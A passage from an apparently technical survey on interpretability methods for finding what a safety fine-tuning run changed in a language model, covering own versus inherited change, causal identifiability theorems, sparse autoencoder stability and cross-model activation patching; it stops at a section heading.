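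The recorded activations contain f(p) and f′(p′) but not f′(p), which neither model computes in a normal run. A developer with both sets of weights can compute it exactly, up to rounding, by feeding the base model's recorded input into the tuned component. Doing this for every component takes about as much compute as one more forward pass. For an attention head, p has to include the residual stream at every position the head can attend to.

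The developer could just as well have added and subtracted f(p′), which gives

f′(p′) − f(p) = [f′(p′) − f(p′)] + [f(p′) − f(p)]

The two splits generally disagree. For example, if f(p) = 2p, f′(p) = 3p, p = 1 and p′ = 4, the output rises from 2 to 12, a shift of 10. Under the first split, 1 of this is own change and 9 is inherited, while under the second, 4 is own change and 6 is inherited. Budhathoki and colleagues regard the choice of order as arbitrary and average over both, following the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. In this example, the averages are 2.5 for own change and 7.5 for inherited change.

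For a safety run, the average can hide how one component's change depends on another's. Suppose training teaches an early component to write a "dangerous request" marker into the residual stream, and teaches a later head to produce a refusal when it reads the marker. The base model's stream never contains the marker, so at p the later head behaves as it did before training. Its own change is zero, and its whole shift counts as inherited. At p′ the same shift counts entirely as own change, because the base version of the head would not have responded to the marker. A developer who computed only the first split would conclude that training had not changed this head. It seems better to report both values, since a large gap between them is a sign that a component's change depends on changes upstream.

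If training did not change a component's function, the component's own change is zero on every prompt, in either order. An own change of zero doesn't prove that the function is unchanged, because two different functions can give the same output on a particular input. Own changes can point in opposite directions on different prompts and cancel when averaged, so taking the size of the change on each prompt before averaging is safer.

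### When only activations are available

An outside auditor may have access to recorded activations from both models but not to their weights. The auditor can then learn f′(p) only if the tuned component happened to receive the input p on some other prompt.

For example, a component in the base model might return "true" when its input is greater than 5, and receive inputs from 0 to 9. If training changes something upstream so that the inputs run from 10 to 19 in the tuned model, the component always returns "true". Its rule may be unchanged, or training may have replaced it with one that returns "true" for every input. The recorded activations are consistent with both. A developer with the weights could tell which by giving the component an input of 3, since only the original rule would return "false".

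Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that recorded data can separate two hypotheses only if they disagree on at least one of the inputs the experiment reached. If a function fits the data, adding a term that is zero at every input the experiment reached produces another function that fits just as well.

Partial coverage may still provide very little evidence. Kadu and colleagues studied patching, which means overwriting an activation with one from another run, in 185 runs on three language models. The hypotheses they considered were cubic polynomials in two activations, and patching one place at a time could in principle distinguish all of them. But in 171 of the runs, an interaction they had predicted between the two places was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both at once.

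Statistical tests for changed functions have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that one such test assumes a variable's parents have the same distribution in both datasets, which is a strong assumption when upstream mechanisms may have changed. In a transformer, a component's input is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, so inputs will rarely match exactly between the two models once anything upstream has changed. The auditor can fit a regression to the tuned component and extrapolate to p, but the answer then depends on the form of the regression.

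### Weight changes that leave the function intact

Even with the weights, the answer depends on where the developer measures. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the rescaling of a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a as

(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α) for any α > 0

Setting α = 2 gives the earlier example, in which doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones left the block's output the same. A developer who measures own change at the neuron finds that its output has doubled on the same input. The next step, from the neuron to the block's output, also appears to have changed, because it now returns half as much per unit of activation. Both are false targets, because the block still computes the same function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for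 ReLU Networks* (2026) states that a quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the particular choice of weights, not of the function the network learned.

Attention heads have more of this freedom, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can read, and their dot products determine where it attends. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. Many current models rotate queries and keys to encode position, which restricts the choice of matrices. The value vectors, which the head copies, have a similar freedom. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that only the product of the value and output matrices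 can be identified from the head's output.

A developer who compares query vectors might therefore find that every one changed in a head that attends and writes exactly as before. According to *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026), this freedom is visible only if one looks at queries and keys separately, and disappears once they combine into attention scores.

Measurements at an intermediate point can mislead even when the changes they detect are real. In a synthetic test, Asiaee fine-tuned three heads of a small transformer, then copied them into three distractor heads whose outputs were scaled down to a twentieth. Ranking heads by how far their activations moved had identified the original three exactly without the distractors, but adding them reduced the overlap to 0.48, where 1 is perfect, because the activations were measured before the outputs were scaled down.

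It is less clear whether real training runs rescale weights in this way. Gradient descent cannot do so in the idealised case where its steps are infinitely small. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that the weights then always move at right angles to the direction that would merely rescale them. Quantities such as the difference between the squared sizes of two adjacent weight matrices therefore stay constant, whereas a pure rescaling would change them.

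But *Neural Mechanics* (2020) finds that weight decay, momentum and finite step sizes all break these conservation laws. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) also ran numerical checks on a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimiser. For attention layers and two-layer linear networks, they found no conserved quantities except when every dimension was one. The quantities may therefore drift in practice, but none of these results measures how much they drift during fine-tuning.

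One remedy is to put weights into a standard form before comparing them, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does for ReLU networks. Some weights that compute the same function may still differ after this step. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe two neurons with incoming weight 0, one with bias 0 and the other with bias −1. Both always return zero, but no rescaling turns one into the other. Comparing what a whole head or MLP block adds to the residual stream avoids the problem, because weights that compute the same function produce the same output.

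Changes to larger parts can still cancel out. If training adds a vector to one head's output and subtracts the same vector from the output of another head in the same layer, both heads change but the layer's output stays the same.

### Several explanations for one network

Own change has a definite value once the developer has chosen the components, but explanations of how a network carries out a task are much less definite. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. On average, a circuit's activations were consistent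 with about 536 ways of labeling its neurons as logic gates.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps when values were swapped between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the circuit search with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of valid readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of valid readings, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

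This is a serious problem for anyone who compares two models by comparing explanations of them. With 85 perfect circuits available, two searches on the same network could return different ones, and the developer would see a difference that training didn't cause. The developer can check for this by running the whole procedure twice on the base model, with different random seeds, and measuring how large a "change" results.

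Toy networks may exaggerate the problem, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that theirs differ drastically from language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three language models with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 selected neurons usually made the model give the intermediate answer, Simba, instead of Scar. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

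For some of the questions where the full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer. This suggests that a confident behaviour may be easier to localise, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

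*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make when searching for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This suggests that the competing circuits are not just different descriptions of the same computation.

Some researchers reply that explanations need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss this view, which holds that an explanation is good enough if it predicts behaviour and allows someone to control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for a developer who only wants to block an output, but it is less helpful to one who wants to know what training changed, because two explanations that predict behaviour equally well may disagree about what changed.

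Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is correct either. Sparsity failed to single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where two minimal explanations are mirror images, so no simplicity criterion that treats both alike could choose between them. The same paper argues that more varied interventions would work better, because networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, and a simple deletion test can't distinguish them. If several explanations remain, it recommends reporting all of them.

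Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. On their account, if removing a circuit stops refusals, this shows that the removal affects the model's behavior on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the refusal mechanism.

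### What is identifiable for a named component

A developer who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can prove that training changed the function of a head or MLP block by finding one input on which the two versions return different outputs, beyond rounding error. Proving that a component did not change is harder. The two versions could agree on a million prompts and still differ on some rare trigger, so the developer needs to show that the weights are identical or are related by a transformation that provably preserves the function.

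The own change at p and the own change at p′ are both identifiable on every prompt the developer runs. The data do not determine a single correct way to divide the shift between them, or a size below which a change stops mattering. These values also do not determine which components are responsible for new refusals, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with each component's output.

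Activations alone identify less, but they can be enough at the earliest layer where any component's output differs between the models. If the token vectors are the same, all the attention heads in that layer receive identical inputs in both models, so any shift in a head's output must come from a change in that head. If no head's output shifted, the same holds for the MLP block after them. Beyond that point the inputs differ, and the auditor again needs overlap or weights. Supervised fine-tuning of the whole network usually changes the first layer at least slightly, so this guarantee rarely extends any deeper.

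## When the variables are learned features

A claim such as "training taught the model to recognise harmful requests" is about a feature, not an attention head or an MLP block. The developer can compute how each head's function changed, but the network's architecture doesn't show how it represents "this request is harmful". If the feature is a direction in the residual stream, many components may write to it and read from it, and the developer has to find that direction before testing whether training changed it.

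Causal representation learning studies this harder problem, in which the researcher must infer the variables, their causal links and the intervention targets from measurements that mix the variables. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of images, where a causal graph over pixels would be of little use because the same pixel may show unrelated things in different pictures. The useful variables are the objects, which the camera doesn't record separately.

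### Why one dataset is not enough

The usual set-up has d hidden variables, V₁ to V_d, which follow a structural causal model, and measurements

X = f(V)

where f is the mixing function. In a network, V would be the features and X the activation vector at some layer. If features are directions, f is linear, because the activation vector is then a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The researcher sees only X.

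von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* why a single dataset can't determine V. The hidden variables are themselves functions of noise terms, so one could just as well call the noise terms the variables and absorb everything else into the mixing function. Suppose harmfulness is V₁ = U₁ and the tendency to refuse is V₂ = V₁ + U₂. The same activations also fit a model whose two variables are harmfulness and "refusal beyond what harmfulness predicts", which is U₂. These two have no causal link at all. Zhang and colleagues show that even if f is a polynomial of a suitable kind, one dataset determines the variables only up to an invertible linear transformation, and any causal graph can explain it.

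Some ambiguity is harmless. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventions cannot determine the order in which the variables are listed or the units in which they are measured, so results in this field usually identify the variables only up to relabelling and rescaling.

Additional datasets help if something stays the same across them. The standard assumption is that f is identical in every dataset and only some of the mechanisms differ.

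### What a single before-and-after pair determines

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, a later paper from some of the researchers behind UT-IGSP, work through a case with two hidden variables and two datasets. In the first explanation of the data, Z₂ is pure noise and

Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂

X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Both noise terms have variance 1 in the first dataset, and the intervention cuts the variance of Z₂ to 1/4. In the second explanation, Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, the intervention is the same, and

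X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂

X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂

Under either explanation, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8, the variance of X₂ falls from 13 to 6.25, and their covariance goes from −16 to −7. With Gaussian noise, the two datasets contain no further information, so they can't show whether Z₂ causes Z₁.

The two explanations do agree on the target, since Z₂ equals X₁ + X₂ in both. A researcher could find this direction without choosing between them, because the inverse covariance matrices of the two datasets differ by a matrix with 3 in every entry, which identifies X₁ + X₂. More generally, Squires and colleagues prove that in a linear system, a change to one hidden variable's mechanism changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank 1 if the variable has no causes and rank 2 if it has some. By the same algebra, changes to m mechanisms give a rank of at most 2m. If the linear model with a fixed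 f were roughly right, a low-rank difference would therefore suggest that a training run had changed only a few features.

This reading of a rank of 1 also assumes that a change to a variable with causes alters how it depends on them, not just its noise. Without that assumption, X₁ + X₂ might be only the noise term of some other variable. If the arrow runs from Z₂ to Z₁ and the intervention is on Z₁, the pair is enough to identify the target and the arrow, but preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that it is not enough to identify the variables themselves.

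### How many interventions the theorems need

In the linear case, Squires and colleagues can recover everything from the undisturbed dataset plus d perfect interventions, one on each hidden variable. A perfect intervention removes the variable's dependence on its causes. In the worst case, fewer than d interventions are not enough. With soft interventions, one can learn from d datasets which variables are upstream of which, but not which links are direct.

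*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) keeps the linear causal model but allows a nonlinear f, and again finds that d interventions are sufficient and necessary. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) covers the case of more hidden variables than measurements, which is relevant because researchers often suppose that a network represents more features than its activation vector has entries. One perfect intervention per variable is still enough if the noise is non-Gaussian, but covariances alone no longer provide enough information.

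Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not assume linearity. For two hidden variables, they prove identifiability from the undisturbed dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable, under a condition that rules out coincidences between the old and new mechanisms. For any larger number, they require two different perfect interventions on each variable. The researcher must know which datasets form a pair but needn't know which variable a pair targets. The theorem also assumes that the number of variables is known, f is smooth and invertible, and the densities are positive everywhere.

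Fine-tuning is a soft intervention, so the result of Zhang and colleagues is closest to the developer's case. It requires at least one soft intervention on each hidden variable and a polynomial f. The proof starts with a search for a combination of measurements whose distribution changes in exactly one kind of dataset. Under a strengthened faithfulness assumption, such a combination must be a variable with no causes, and the datasets in which it changes are the ones that target it. Removing those variables and repeating the search gives the next ones downstream. This procedure counts the hidden variables, groups the datasets by target, and determines which targets are upstream of others. With a further assumption, it also recovers the exact graph.

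A developer can identify the intervention targets only by their positions in this graph. If harmfulness causes refusal, the developer can't use the data to distinguish refusal from refusal plus any multiple of harmfulness, because a soft intervention on either one fits equally well. The developer would learn that a run had changed something downstream of harmfulness, but not which direction in activation space corresponds to refusal.

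| Result | Causal model and mixing | Datasets for d variables | What they determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Both linear | d + 1, with perfect interventions | Variables, graph and targets |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Both unrestricted in form | 2d, in known pairs, with perfect interventions | Variables, graph and targets |
| Zhang and colleagues | General model, polynomial mixing | At least d + 1, with soft interventions | Graph and targets, but not the variables |

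A training run provides two datasets, which amount to one intervention. For a small dictionary of 4,096 features, the first theorem would need 4,097 datasets and the second would need 8,192.

Sample size is a smaller obstacle, because a developer can generate activations far more cheaply than a laboratory can sequence cells. In simulations with 5 hidden variables and 10 measurements, Squires and colleagues used 2,500 to 250,000 samples per dataset. They used up to 100 million when they based the model on cancer-cell data with weaker effects.

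Zhang and colleagues applied their method to cells in which biologists had activated one or two genes. After training on 105 single-gene datasets, it predicted average gene activity for 112 gene pairs that were not in its training data, with an R² of 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that responded most. For some pairs, though, it predicted the wrong subpopulation of cells. The method can therefore make useful predictions even when the hidden variables remain ambiguous, but these results depended on having a separate dataset for each gene.

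### When the targets are totally unknown

In *Causal Component Analysis*, Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) simplify the problem by assuming the causal graph is known. Anything impossible in this setting is also impossible when the graph is unknown. If the intervention targets are also known, one perfect intervention per variable is enough to recover all the variables up to rescaling. With soft interventions, each recovered variable may be a mixture of the true variable and its ancestors. Perfect interventions on all but one variable are not enough if the remaining variable has causes in the graph.

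If the intervention targets are totally unknown, the variables can't be identified from any number of datasets, because every intervention might have changed only the same variable. For example, two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance that are never intervened on can be rotated into each other without altering any of the data. Liang and colleagues conclude that identifying all the variables requires at least one intervention on each.

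This is compatible with the other theorems, where the targets are also called unknown, but only in the sense that the researcher doesn't know which dataset belongs to which variable. Those theorems still assume that the interventions cover every variable. There is no reason to assume this of a safety run, which presumably leaves many features, such as those for French grammar, nearly untouched. A developer might not mind if those features stay ambiguous, but the theorems for full recovery don't establish how well one can identify the few features a run did change when most of the others never vary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave weaker forms of identifiability to future work.

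A safety run may also change many features at once. Liang and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention, and prove that repeated fat-hand interventions on the same block of variables can separate the block from everything else. This requires as many interventions as the block has variables, or one more if variables outside the block affect it. The variables inside the block may remain mixed.

### Could checkpoints or repeated runs count?

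A developer can save many intermediate checkpoints during one run, and each supplies another dataset. But if the run strengthens the same features throughout, a hundred checkpoints amount to a hundred interventions on the same targets, and all other features remain as ambiguous as before. Checkpoints would be more useful if training changed features one at a time, so that neighbouring checkpoints differed in only one feature, but the developer would need evidence that this had happened.

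Repeating the run with a new random seed has the same weakness, because the training data and objective still push the model towards the same changes. Repeated runs look more like the pairs of interventions in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, which could come from one experimental set-up with different settings. A second run with a stronger training signal might form such a pair with the first, but the theorem requires each intervention to affect a single variable and cut it off from its causes, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do either.

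The block result seems a better fit. Checkpoints from one run could serve as repeated interventions on the same block, which might distinguish the space of features that training changed from the rest. The theorem still requires perfect interventions, known targets, and other datasets that cover the remaining variables, so it gives a reason to try this approach but doesn't guarantee that it will work. Separate runs that each teach one narrow behaviour would more closely resemble the gene experiments but would require many more runs.

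All of these proposals require f to stay fixed. That assumption is safer in biology, where disabling a gene doesn't alter the sequencing machine, than in a neural network, where training can change the direction that represents a feature. If the "harmful" feature moves to a new direction but the model detects it exactly as before, a method that assumes a fixed f will wrongly attribute the move to a changed mechanism. Starting every run from the same base model probably limits this drift but does not rule it out.

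The developer's matched pairs of activations may help, since Zhang and colleagues use only unpaired data. If f is linear and fixed, the difference between the two activation vectors for a prompt contains only the directions of features whose values changed, which are the targets and the features downstream of them. This may narrow the search to a small subspace. Within that subspace, each feature's own change is still mixed with the change it inherits from upstream features.

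### Do sparse autoencoders supply the variables?

Interpretability researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which relies on sparsity instead of interventions. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ Dz + b

where b is a constant vector, the columns of D are the directions in a large dictionary, and z is a code with mostly zero entries. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and the code gives the strength of each latent on that input. A common version, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of the code. The dictionary comes from a single model's activations, so nobody needs a second dataset. Whether those activations and the sparsity limit determine the dictionary is another identifiability question.

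*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a sparse autoencoder (SAE) nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. This doesn't guarantee that the SAE finds the features the network really uses, but it is a prerequisite, because two substantially different dictionaries can't both be right.

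Even a perfectly stable dictionary may allow several codes for the same activation. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1), ignoring their lengths. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, and also 2 times the third plus 2 times the fourth. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, but they share no active latents. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove an impossibility theorem.

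To exclude such cases, they require an approximate restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This means that combining latents roughly preserves the length of the code, so the directions involved are nearly at right angles. Checking every combination would be infeasible, so the condition covers only latents that are active on one or the other of two inputs drawn from the data. The theorem of near-identifiability also assumes that

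- both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error
- latents occur in varied enough combinations, so that, for instance, no two always appear together
- the strengths of the active latents vary enough within each combination.

Under these conditions, two dictionaries and their codes agree up to an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that the original last condition was too weak and replaced it. The guarantee applies only to the activation distribution the SAEs were trained on.

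They then measured agreement on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The activations had 768 entries, and each dictionary had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. For each type of SAE, they trained several copies that differed only in the random seed and matched the latents of each pair as well as possible. In the results below, overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

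| Type of SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK, which also allows negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE, which adds a penalty based on the isometry condition | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME, which adds a multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For the standard TopK version, an overlap of 0.398 means two seeds share roughly 23 of the 40 active latents. A cosine similarity of 0.813 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so the two directions are much closer than unrelated directions would be in 768 dimensions, but not the same. Allowing negative strengths raises the number of shared latents to about 31 of 40.

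The most accurate SAE was also the least stable. On artificial data with independently drawn directions, iSAE-ME had an almost perfect overlap of 0.997, so the theory works where its assumptions hold. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap on real activations comes mostly from the optimisation, though the dictionaries may also be too small. Ordinary usefulness tests don't reveal the instability. All four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at recovering concepts specified in advance, even though their stability differed greatly.

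### When a feature looks new

The simplest way to look for new features is to train one SAE on the base model and another on the tuned model, then list the latents in the second dictionary that have no close match in the first. As with circuits, the developer also needs a baseline, which here comes from comparing two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds. If the list has 800 latents and the baseline comparison leaves 700 unmatched, fine-tuning is needed to explain only about 100 of the 800, and the developer can't tell from this comparison which 100.

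A looser standard for matching would shorten the list but could hide real changes. If matched directions typically differ by 36 degrees between seeds, a standard that allows that difference would also allow a 30-degree rotation caused by fine-tuning.

A developer could train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each model and call a latent new only if it recurs across the tuned model's SAEs and is missing from all the base model's. This makes it less likely that a latent looks new only because of the random seed. But the base model's SAEs may all miss a feature that the model has, for example because the feature is rare in their training data and an SAE with limited latents reconstructs the activations better by using them for other features. The developer should therefore also check whether the base model's activations along the new latent's direction already separate harmful from harmless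 requests. If they do, the base model had this information before the safety run. If they don't, it might still represent harmfulness along another direction.

Using one SAE for both models avoids having to match features across two dictionaries, but if the SAE was trained only on the base model's activations, the near-identifiability guarantee doesn't extend to the tuned model's. A crosscoder is trained on both models together, though it can produce false positives of its own.

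A latent that passes all these tests still may not be an intervention target. An SAE supplies candidate variables but not the causal links between them, so the dictionary alone is not enough to determine whether the latent appeared because its own mechanism changed or because of a change upstream.

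## Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model

The differences that a developer finds by comparing activations, such as a latent that appears only in the tuned model, may have no effect on the tuned model's answers. Cross-model activation patching tests for an effect directly. The developer runs the base model on a prompt, replaces some of its activations with the tuned model's activations on the same prompt, and checks whether the base model now behaves like the tuned one.

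### How a patch works

Most activation patching uses one model and two prompts. The cross-model version uses one prompt and two models:

1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and save the output of every candidate component, such as each attention head and MLP block.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt. At each chosen component, discard the output and insert the saved one.
3. Let the base model compute everything after that point with its own weights.
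4. Score the result, for instance by the log-probability of a reference answer, and average over many prompts.

The recovery of a set of components S is then

recovery(S) = (score of patched model − score of base model) / (score of tuned model − score of base model)

Suppose the average log-probability of a refusal is −6 in the base model, −2 in the tuned model and −3 in the base model with a patch. The patch has reproduced 3 of the 4 units of difference, a recovery of 75 per cent. Recovery is negative if the patch lowers the log-probability below −6. It can also exceed 100 per cent, because the patched network is a hybrid of the two models and sometimes gives refusals a higher log-probability than either does.

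A crude patch, such as one that makes the model refuse everything, could still achieve high recovery. Asiaee therefore also measures off-domain interference, the average absolute change that the patch causes in the base model's score on other tasks. Improvements count as interference too, since the aim is to find components specific to one behaviour. But some interference is legitimate, because if fine-tuning itself changed the model's behaviour on other tasks, a patch that perfectly reproduces the tuned model will change it by the same amount.

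The patching ceiling is the recovery when the developer patches every candidate component at once. Candidate lists usually leave out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so the ceiling may differ from 100 per cent. A low ceiling suggests that training changed something outside the list. Patching fewer components can give a recovery above the ceiling, because adding components to a patch sometimes lowers recovery.

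In the earlier notation, a patch replaces f(p) with f′(p′). It therefore copies both the component's own change and its inherited change, so high recovery doesn't show that training changed the component.

### The first uses

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why training models on arithmetic also made them better at tracking which object is in which box. They gave models the contents of seven boxes, in the form "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered 66 per cent of these questions correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82 per cent correctly.

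In the base model, 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce the full 66 per cent. The same 72 heads in the arithmetic models, with all other heads held at their average outputs, reached 72 or 73 per cent. A new search in each of those models found a larger circuit of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one and worked in the same way. Some heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass the position along, and the Value Fetcher heads use it to fetch the object's name.

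Prakash and colleagues then patched one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the Value Fetcher heads alone raised its accuracy to that of the tuned models, but these heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already include any improvements in earlier heads. Patching the heads that pass the position along also produced a large gain, so at least part of the improvement seems to start before the Value Fetchers. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the additional heads and improvements in the shared ones contribute, but their patches don't separate the two effects.

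In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-small on data that matched the task. The data were sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. They measured how much higher the model's logit was for the right name than for the repeated one (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). This margin was 3.55 before training, 6.32 after one pass through the data and 26.83 after a hundred.

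Chhabra and colleagues call the underlying change circuit amplification. Heads in the original circuit performed their functions more strongly, new heads began performing the same functions, and some backup heads, which are normally active only when the main ones fail, became main heads. Even heads that lower the right answer's score grew stronger. The new heads contributed little in the long run. After a hundred passes, the original heads alone came within about 0.4 logits of the enlarged circuit's margin. When Chhabra and colleagues copied only the attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to) from the tuned model into the original one, heads throughout the original circuit performed better.

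Training on corrupted sentences that ended with a random name stopped the heads that normally copy the right name from copying it. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to earlier heads, which normally steer the copying heads away from the repeated name but now steered them away from both names. The copying heads may therefore have failed mostly because of the input they received from these earlier heads. Retraining on clean sentences restored the original circuit within a few passes through the data and made it stronger than before.

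Other researchers have since patched whole layers between base and preference-tuned models, as in *Alignment is Localized* (2025).

### When a patch reproduces the tuned model exactly

Suppose, as an idealised case, that training changed only the functions of the components in a set T. Asiaee proves that if the developer patches the output of every component in T, the base model gives the same output as the tuned model on every input.

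The proof is by induction through the network, from input to output. The patch gives each component in T its tuned value. A component outside T computes the same function in both models, so if all its inputs have their tuned values, its output does too. Both models receive the same prompt, so every component in the patched model has its tuned value.

If patching a set does not reproduce the tuned model, the set must be missing at least one changed component. But a successful patch doesn't show that the set includes every changed component. In the earlier chain from X to Y to Z, training reversed Y's rule, and Z copies Y. Patching either Y or Z makes the base model match the tuned one, even though Z's rule never changed.

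Full fine-tuning changes nearly every component, so T would be most of the network and the proposition would have little practical use. Asiaee therefore approximates the recovery of a smaller set. Let Δₘ be the difference between the tuned and base activations of component m. On one prompt, patching the set S changes the score by

Σ gₘ · Δₘ + R, summing over the components m in S

where gₘ is the gradient, or how fast the score changes as the activation of m changes while the other patched components stay fixed. The remainder R is at most ½ · H · ‖Δ‖², where H is the largest curvature of the score between the base and tuned activations and ‖Δ‖ is the combined size of the changes. The sum is accurate if the activations moved only a little or the score is nearly linear in them.

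Scoring each component separately and adding up the results can count an effect twice. Suppose v copies u, z copies v, and the score is z. If training raises u by 1, v and z also rise by 1. Copying either u or v from the tuned model into the base model then raises the score by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, although training raised the score by only 1.

| Patch | Change in z |
|---|---|
| u alone | 1 |
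| v alone | 1 |
| u and v together | 1 |

Adding the separate scores gives 2, twice the real effect. When the developer patches both, the value of v is fixed, so u can no longer influence z and the gradient of z with respect to u is zero. Five high-scoring components in a row may therefore reflect a single change that has been measured five times. Asiaee uses the separate scores only to rank components, then patches the top few together and measures their joint recovery.

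The example also shows why the ranking can't identify intervention targets. Component v gets the same score as u, although v itself did not change.

### Tests with planted changes

To check whether patching finds the right components, Asiaee built models in which those components were known. Asiaee trained a small transformer with 16 heads to read a label from three positions in a sequence, then moved the label to three other positions and fine-tuned only three heads to find it there. A harder version includes the three distractor heads described earlier, whose activations change strongly but whose outputs hardly matter.

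The table shows the overlap between the three heads each method chose and the three that Asiaee had trained. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method of choosing three heads | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Try every set of three and keep the one with the highest recovery | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Add one head at a time, each time the one that helps most | 0.90 | 0.80 |
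| Rank heads by gradient times change | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Rank heads by recovery when patched alone | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Rank heads by size of activation change | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Choose at random | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With distractors present, patching did much better than activation size (0.80 versus 0.48), but with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.15, five seeds are too few to estimate the gap precisely. The fast method, which patches each head alone, did noticeably worse than the searches that patch heads together.

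The search tried every set of three heads, so its score of 0.80 can't be due to missing the best set. The average and its standard error imply that in two of the five seeds, the winning set contained two of the trained heads and one other head. In those seeds, a wrong set recovered the behaviour at least as well as the right one. Part of the reason may be that Asiaee patched each head's result before it entered the residual stream. Training had also changed how the result enters the stream, and the patch didn't include that change, so even without distractors the best set recovered only about 71 per cent of the gain. In a separate linear model with 20 variables, the patch covered every change. The planted set recovered 100 per cent of the gain, and adding variables one at a time found exactly that set with or without distractors.

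### Five components out of 408

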